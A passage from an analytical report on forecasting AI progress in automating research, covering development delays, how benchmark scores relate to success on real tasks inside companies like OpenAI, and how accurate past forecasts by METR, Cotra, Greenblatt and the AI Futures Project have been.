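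Current AI systems don't do all the research, so *r* alone cannot predict the next few models. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. If human staff and computing keep growing at their old rates, AI has to help more and more to sustain the new speed. A constant tenfold boost to researchers would therefore produce a burst of progress that fades. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how well supported that finding is.

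### Deliberate delay

Developers can also slow progress on purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

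*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a mechanism that would explain such a small effect. If a company limits its large training runs but keeps looking for better algorithms, it accumulates unused improvements, and the new model benefits from all of them at once when training resumes.

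A delay like this should barely change a projection based on dates, apart from a gap before the next release. It matters more for a projection based on generations, because the next model arrives later and shows a larger gain over the previous one. At 0.17 log-odds per month, six extra weeks would add about 0.2 log-odds to that gain.

Broader limits could have a lasting effect. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to cross limits based on loss and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal and would also restrict work on new pretraining algorithms, but they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI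 researchers with further training. Forecasters can't tell from past success rates whether companies will adopt such limits or keep to them, so they have to treat an agreement as a separate scenario.

### When one driver replaces another

The history of AI gives some reason to expect the trend to continue, even without knowing what will drive it next. Larger pretraining runs produced much of the early progress. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added a new source of gains in 2024, and by 2026 pretraining was improving faster again while AI did more of the research. METR's time horizon kept growing exponentially through these changes, and its doubling time got shorter, so it would have been wrong to predict a plateau because one method was running out.

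The steadiness of overall progress is probably more than luck. When a method's gains shrink, developers move money and staff to whatever currently improves their models most, so overall progress can be steadier than progress from any single method. Success rates could therefore keep rising even if reinforcement learning soon hits a limit.

But the drivers are not independent. All of them need money, and most need computing for experiments, so a collapse in investment or a long shortage of chips would slow them together. A binding agreement between developers could do the same. The record contains no such shock, so it isn't evidence that the trend would survive one. It also contains only a few changes of driver, and although developers found a replacement each time, they may not always do so.

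Aggregate progress can also stay on trend while progress on a particular set of tasks slows. Reinforcement learning sped up gains in mathematics and programming, but Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2. A forecaster who projects success rates for one kind of research needs evidence that the newest cause of gains helps with that kind of research.

AI laboratories have already resolved much of the uncertainty about what will drive gains in the next release. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2 in overall capability. A fall in investment in 2027 could not undo that gain, but the fifth release from now may depend on methods nobody has found yet.

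## Do gains on automatically scored tasks carry over to everyday research?

Gains on automatically scored tasks seem to carry over partly to everyday research. During 2026, agents' success rate on tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them rose about as fast as their benchmark scores, but from a much lower level. Nobody has yet established a similar trend for work that depends on judgment, such as choosing what to try next or deciding whether a result matters.

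### Passing tests and being accepted

In August 2025, METR published an experiment on whether code that passes its tests is good enough to use. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had already resolved all 18, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for their solutions. The agent could not see those tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time.

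METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the projects could not have added any of them to their code without substantial further work. Four had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four, a third of the time the developers took per issue.

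Four submissions is a very small sample. If half of all the code that passes such tests were good enough to merge, all four would still fall short 6% of the time. The two projects also have stricter standards than most because hundreds of people contribute to them. The model is also long out of date.

The experiment is still useful because it separates the difficulty of the tasks from the standard of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. With a slope of 1, that implies a 43% success rate on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% the agent achieved on the tests. So the issues were about as hard as METR's usual tasks, and the rate fell to zero only because the reviewers required more than passing the tests.

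Forecasts depend on whether a stricter standard delays the trend by a fixed time or slows it. If the standard always lowers the log-odds of success by 2, people accept 12% of submissions when 50% pass the tests, 35% when 80% pass, and 72% when 95% pass. Acceptance then follows the same curve as test results, about 14 months later at the pace of MLE-bench. But if documentation and code quality improve more slowly than the ability to pass tests, the delay gets longer with each generation. METR saw the agent making some progress on these goals and thought they might be improving at a similar pace, but it had tested only one model.

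### Success rates inside OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reports how often agents succeeded at tasks from its own researchers, as judged by an AI classifier. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention, so counting only unaided successes would cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half.

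A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives that report's estimated success rates without human intervention. The last column adds the monthly change in log-odds.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
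| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.15 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.18 |

The best score on MLE-bench rose by 0.14 per month, and METR's time horizon implies a rise of 0.13 to 0.17 per month. Success on everyday tasks at OpenAI therefore rose at least as fast as those benchmarks imply. This is the best evidence so far that the gains carry over, but it comes from one company that classified its own data, and part of the rise may be due to changes in what researchers asked agents to do.

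Success also varies widely by type of work, so a single success rate for "research" would hide large differences. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The difference of 2.4 in log-odds is more than a year of progress at the pace in the table.

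In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction matters a great deal, since agents working alone still failed 65% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October.

An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if little is lost when it fails and the failures are easy to spot. The Rundown AI described a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. That suggests the agents are valuable, but it can't be converted into a success rate.

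### Why a rate measured in use is hard to project

Benchmark tasks stay fixed, but researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. Suppose a model has a time horizon of one hour and researchers give it one-hour tasks, so it succeeds half the time. If its successor has a two-hour horizon and they give it two-hour tasks, the success rate is still 50%, even though the new model would succeed on 67% of the old tasks (with a slope of 1). A forecaster who saw only these success rates would conclude that progress had stopped.

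OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks. The same is happening outside research. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examined the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent software. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

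Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes part of this effect. But a three-hour task in October may be less clearly specified than one in March, or need more knowledge of the company's systems. If so, the table understates the improvement.

Changes in how researchers delegate can also make progress look faster than it is. Researchers may stop making requests that fail, write better instructions, or assign a different mix of work. Suppose agents do only two kinds of task, and their success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of all tasks, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 57% without any change in the models. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise between March and October can't be attributed to capability alone.

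Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can also bias the measured success rate. If a classifier can't determine the outcome of 30% of tasks and finds that half of the rest succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The missing tasks are unlikely to be a random sample, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis drew the right conclusion. The measured rate therefore probably represents checkable work better than work that needs judgment.

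A company could avoid most of these problems by saving a random sample of its researchers' requests, with the code and data as they were at the time, and testing every new model on it. People would still have to judge many of the results, and later models might have trained on the company's own solutions. But the company could see how much of the rise in success rates came from the models. It could also measure success rates in current use to see what researchers now do with them.

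### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tests judgment more directly. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the update's tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

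Designing an evaluation is more like everyday research than most benchmark tasks are. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring, anticipate how a model might pass without the ability being tested, and judge whether the result would change anyone's mind. A program can check that the evaluation runs but can't determine whether it was worth building.

There are still signs of progress. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. The two ratings also can't be plotted on a curve, because nobody knows how much improvement separates them or how much more a model would need to produce a useful design. Measured by the share of useful designs, every result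 so far is zero, as are most scores on FrontierMath Erdős.

Training methods give some reason to expect slower progress on research judgment than on automatically scored tasks. Reinforcement learning needs results that can be judged, so it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take months to show. If this is the main cause of the gap, progress in judgment depends partly on whether developers find a good substitute for automatic scoring, such as AI judges whose standards match those of experienced researchers.

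OpenAI's researchers reported a similar weakness in interviews described by The Rundown AI, criticising the agents' research judgment and complaining about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text agents produced. That fraction is a poor measure of the agents' influence on decisions, because choosing an experiment takes far fewer words than writing the code for it.

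Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The interviews and METR's ratings both suggest that judgment is improving, but neither gives a rate of improvement that a forecaster could extrapolate.

### Naam's comparison with company data

Ramez Naam makes the broadest argument against using benchmarks to project performance on everyday work. He compares the lengths of tasks that agents complete at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI and Google with the lengths implied by extrapolating METR's time horizon. The Google figures come from its model card (a developer's description of a model and its tests) for Gemini 4 Argon.

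For comparable models, Naam calculates that the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario gives ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

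The ratio of 33 is a fairer comparison than 133, which compares the best models on the market with whatever models OpenAI's researchers were using. Even the smaller ratio seriously undermines reading an extrapolated horizon as the length of task that an agent can reliably do at work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set.

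Naam further argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. The March and October success rates allow a rough check. If every task is at the middle of its length range (2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer, using geometric means), a logistic curve through the two rates for each month gives these horizons:

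| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The 80% horizon barely grew, as he says, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's. So whether the gap is growing quickly depends on which success rate the forecaster chooses.

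The two horizons grew at different rates because the fitted slope fell from 1.0 to 0.66, so success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. Agents may have improved most on long tasks while still making occasional mistakes on short ones. Or researchers may have become choosier about which long tasks they hand over, which would flatten the curve without making agents less reliable on short tasks. The published rates are consistent with both explanations. The 80% horizons are also very sensitive to small errors, because they are extrapolated from success rates of only 13% to 46%. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes instead of 16.

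### Do the two horizons measure the same thing?

Naam lists three objections to his argument: that the capability index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some tasks in the company data may be impossible.

The index matters because Naam converts its scores into time horizons instead of using horizons that METR measured. His estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success is also above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR said in May that its measurements were unreliable. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, allow a comparison without the index. A 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, five or six times OpenAI's internal figure for March. If METR's 80% horizon then doubled every four months, it would have been about 17 times OpenAI's by October. So the choice of index may account for a factor of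 about two in Naam's ratio, but the gap is still large without it.

An Anthropic lead over OpenAI is a weaker explanation. At a doubling every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to 20 months of progress, and OpenAI is nowhere near that far behind on public benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier, by 28 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He also criticises Anthropic for redacting the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

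Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The share can rise because Claude succeeds more often or because staff assign it more work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates.

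Impossible tasks could distort the comparison much more. A researcher may ask for something that the data can't support or that needs access the agent doesn't have. Such requests cap the success rate, as faulty benchmark problems do, and the effect is especially large at the 80% success threshold. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could reach that threshold on tasks of any length.

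The next table shows OpenAI's 80% horizon recalculated for the possible tasks alone, assuming the same share of tasks was impossible in both length groups and both months.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 3.1 times |

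If 30% of the tasks are impossible, the horizon doubles about every four months, as on METR's plot, and most of the support for the claim that the gap is growing disappears. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. Thirty per cent seems high for ordinary requests, since an experiment with a negative result can still be a successful task, but 15% is plausible. The most direct way to find out would be to have people examine a random sample of the failures.

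The way the two horizons measure human time may explain more of the gap than any of the three objections. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the code, and on real changes to METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are based on its own researchers, who know their systems well, a task that takes one hour on its scale could take many hours on METR's. Correcting for a factor of 5 to 18 would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to between about two and seven.

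A ratio between two horizons can also exaggerate the difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and OpenAI's internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes falls in that range. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same pattern, moving from 12 to 30 minutes would take little improvement. The remaining increase, from 30 minutes to the roughly six and a half hours implied by the extrapolation, is a factor of 13, compared with 33 when starting from 12 minutes.

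The two horizons therefore measure different things. METR's is the length of self-contained task that a model can complete given full instructions and clear success criteria. OpenAI's is the length of task on which researchers get what they wanted without stepping in, so an agent can fail because a colleague forgot to mention something. Naam is right that METR's horizon can't stand in for OpenAI's. But his ratio doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong or that everyday success will stay so far behind.

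Forecasts of success in everyday research should start from success rates measured there, but even these leave the timing very uncertain. If the log-odds of success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks rise by 0.18 a month, the success rate goes from 35% to 80% in about 11 months. If the 80% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time) instead keeps growing as slowly as it did, from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, reaching 80% on those tasks takes nearly seven years. Both projections use OpenAI's data for March and October.

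## How accurate have earlier projections been?

Forecasts for about a year ahead have typically missed benchmark scores by around ten percentage points, and the time horizon by a factor of two to four. Some were too high and others too low, though most of those made since mid-2025 look too low. Forecasts for several years ahead are harder to judge because very few have reached their target dates.

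### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on past data before publishing their projection in February 2025. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the best scores in the next one. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Their two-step method, which predicts a model's rating first, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using a summary of each model's benchmark results instead of the rating reduced it slightly further, to 8.2 points, but the summary was harder to obtain for the leading models.

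They then used the rating to forecast scores on three sets of agent tasks in January 2026. A survey by the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 on the same three sets and two others. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The final scores come from Epoch AI.

| Task set | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
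|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | – | 60% | 72.6% |

Only the first two sets test research, but the others show how well the methods work. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, a typical error of 12 points. That is only slightly worse than the error in their back-test, where some forecasts were for just two months ahead.

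Their RE-Bench forecast was further off. They expected agents to reach a score of 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026, but agents reached it about a year earlier. That was still within their 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so a result outside it was unlikely. They had warned that the forecast might be too low, because it relied on agents with simple scaffolds and ignored recent gains from using more computing per answer. The final score also covers only five of the seven tasks, so it isn't fully comparable.

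On the four sets scored in percentages, the survey's median forecast was off by 10 points on average, compared with 30 points for assuming that scores would stay where they were in early 2025. The largest miss was on Cybench, where Epoch AI suggests that some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend and others expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability.

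The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because the 40.7% score came from the faulty version of the test. The same models would probably have scored higher on the corrected version, which would have made the forecast too low.

SWE-Bench Verified was the only benchmark on which everyone predicted too high a score. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score would reach 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

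The survey's forecast may have been too high partly because respondents seem to have overlooked that an S-curve slows near its ceiling. Between 5% and 10% of the problems are probably faulty, which would limit scores to 90–95%. With a ceiling of 90%, rising from 71.7% to the forecast 88% in a year would have taken 2.4 log-odds of progress, but the actual rise to 80.9% took 0.8. Even with a ceiling of 100%, the models made only half the progress that the forecast needed, so the assumed slope was also too steep.

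### The time horizon

METR's March 2025 extrapolation can be checked against models released at various times since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. The third column below shows how much the horizon would have grown since that release if it had doubled every 207 days, the original paper's estimate.

| Model | Months after the forecast | Horizon on the trend | METR's estimate | Estimate ÷ trend |
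|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 | 1 h 44 min | 2 h 17 min | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 | 2 h 30 min | 4 h 49 min | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 | 3 h 11 min | about 12 h | 3.8 |

The error grew quickly, as it does when the slope is wrong. The trend's figure for Opus 4.6 is below the lower end of METR's interval. The paper's 143-day doubling time for 2024 models would have given 5 hours 21 minutes, still too low but much closer.

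METR's enlarged task set explains only part of this. When METR combined the new estimates with its old ones for the earliest models, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days.

It is too early to check the paper's main forecast, that the horizon will reach one working month by about mid-2029. Kinniment and colleagues' latest estimate is that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to one working month by spring 2027, about two years early and well outside the paper's 80% interval.

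Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, less than a third of that. He had treated the fast case as plausible rather than as his central forecast, so the result counts against the scenario more than against his judgement.

Greenblatt then lowered his expectations. He forecast that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years, and cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon, that rate gives just under five hours for February 2026, but METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 that month. Models had therefore reached the fast case's eight hours about six months late, and his slower forecast already looked too cautious.

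In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By 5 March, after the same change of pace, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

METR may never be able to score either figure precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. The later pace still allows a rough estimate. Starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 96 hours by the end of December. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, it would reach about 43 hours. Both results are above Cotra's 80th percentile, and the higher one is close to her revised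 guess.

Her mathematics forecasts were also too low. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and about a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. Several systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. In August, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) judged that AI had met the second milestone in spirit, although it was unclear whether AI could write up its results well enough. Across all ten of her forecasts, which included games and event planning, progress seemed 30–50% faster than she had expected. She notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

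Cotra also expected models to score about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models probably could not have reached that score before Epoch AI corrected the test in June, because faulty problems had limited even a perfect model to about 57%.

By contrast, her earlier forecasts for 2025, registered in December 2024, were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She still came third out of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

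### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions since publishing *AI 2027*. The scenario was faster than its main authors expected. In replies to readers, the project says Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. Readers had judged the forecast by the graph. One commenter on a post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's 80% horizon in August was 25 minutes.

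The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher could replace the company's human researchers too, so the last row shows a harder milestone moved to an earlier date. The April figures are from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

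None of these dates can be checked for accuracy yet, but the large revisions show that they were unstable. In August, Lifland wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the December 2028 date from the group's original model. Three months later he expected a superhuman researcher in 2027.

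The November revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup below 4%. This looks like a serious forecasting error over a very short period, although that judgment depends on METR's uncertain central estimate.

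Both Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project became more cautious after a period of disappointing progress, and were then surprised by faster progress. The latest revision could be an overreaction to that faster progress. But revising quickly can improve a forecast. Cotra's guess in March fits the later pace much better than her forecast in January.

### Older forecasts and predicted plateaus

Forecasts from before 2024 were often far too low. In August 2021, forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was 50%. *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) covers a 2022 tournament in which people with strong forecasting records gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,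 and AI experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Predictions of a plateau have been no more accurate so far. Gusev and Bernal Neira recall claims in 2022 that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns, and find that progress has passed every plateau predicted since then. At the end of 2024, many people again discussed whether AI progress had stalled. OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was still open, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. Ge and colleagues' curve implied a 200-minute ceiling on the time horizon, which was already out of date when their paper appeared.

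A milder prediction has not yet been resolved. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, estimated that the time horizon was growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing. In November 2026, METR's estimate was still about tenfold a year.

These failures are weaker evidence against a future plateau than they may seem. Many of the predictions were too vague to score, and some were partly right about a single method. In August 2025, for instance, Greenblatt thought pretraining was giving weaker returns than before, but reinforcement learning kept overall progress going. Forecasters can also wrongly predict a plateau many times before one arrives. A projection that developers will use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 has not yet failed.

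### Errors by distance and direction

The table sorts the forecasts by how far ahead they were made. It gives errors in scores in percentage points and errors in the time horizon as factors.

| Distance | Too high | Close | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | *AI 2027*, SWE-Bench Verified (10 points) | – | METR's trend, GPT-5 (1.3 times); AI Futures Project, speed-up from AI |
| 7 to 12 months | Greenblatt's fast case (3.5 times); SWE-Bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues (6 points) and survey (7 points) | Survey, FrontierMath and RE-Bench | METR's trend, Opus 4.5 (1.9 times) and Opus 4.6 (3.8 times); Cotra's 24 hours (roughly 2 to 4 times); Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues (16 points) and survey (20 points); survey, OSWorld (13 points); Pimpale and colleagues, RE-Bench; MATH in 2021–22 (38 points) |
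| Over a year | – | – | Olympiad gold by 2025; METR's one-month horizon (not yet due) |

Within a single projection, shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. METR's trend was off by a factor of 1.3 after five months and 3.8 after eleven. Across different projections, how far ahead a forecast looked explains much less of the error. *AI 2027* missed a software score by 10 points within a few months, while the survey was within a point on FrontierMath a year ahead. For forecasts of up to about a year, the choice of task set seems to matter at least as much as the time range.

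A wrong slope caused most of the large misses. Progress on the time horizon sped up, so METR's long-run trend, Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time and Cotra's January forecast all proved too slow. Pimpale and colleagues similarly underestimated performance on Cybench because nearly all their data predated reasoning models. Slope errors compound, so they are the most damaging kind for long projections.

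Using the wrong type of curve reduced accuracy most where scores were already high, as on SWE-Bench Verified, and in the *AI 2027* graph, where the horizon grew faster than exponentially. Changes to the test mattered most for FrontierMath, where they could make an accurate forecast inaccurate even if the models stayed the same.

### Limits of this record

The table contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. Three of its entries are forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified in 2025, so one slow year on one test accounts for most of the "too high" column. Many of the other entries depend on METR's time horizon. The forecasters also overlap. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027* and helped run the AI Digest survey, which Cotra took part in.

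Nearly all the forecasts also come from 2025 and 2026, when progress on the time horizon sped up. Any method that extended an older trend would have underestimated progress in those years and would overestimate it in a slowdown. The record therefore can't show that forecasters are generally too cautious.

It also favours well-known forecasts. Cotra and the AI Futures Project published predictions that people could score, and then graded themselves. Forecasters who were badly wrong and less open about it are easy to miss. The survey's respondents, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, were also unusual, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

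The most serious gap is in long-range projections. One of the few nearing its target date is Anthropic's March 2025 statement, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. The statement includes no test for deciding whether that has happened.

Accurate short-range forecasts can't fill this gap. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the 2025 scores about as well as those who expected them later, so their accuracy over one year gave almost no indication of which group was right about the following ten years.
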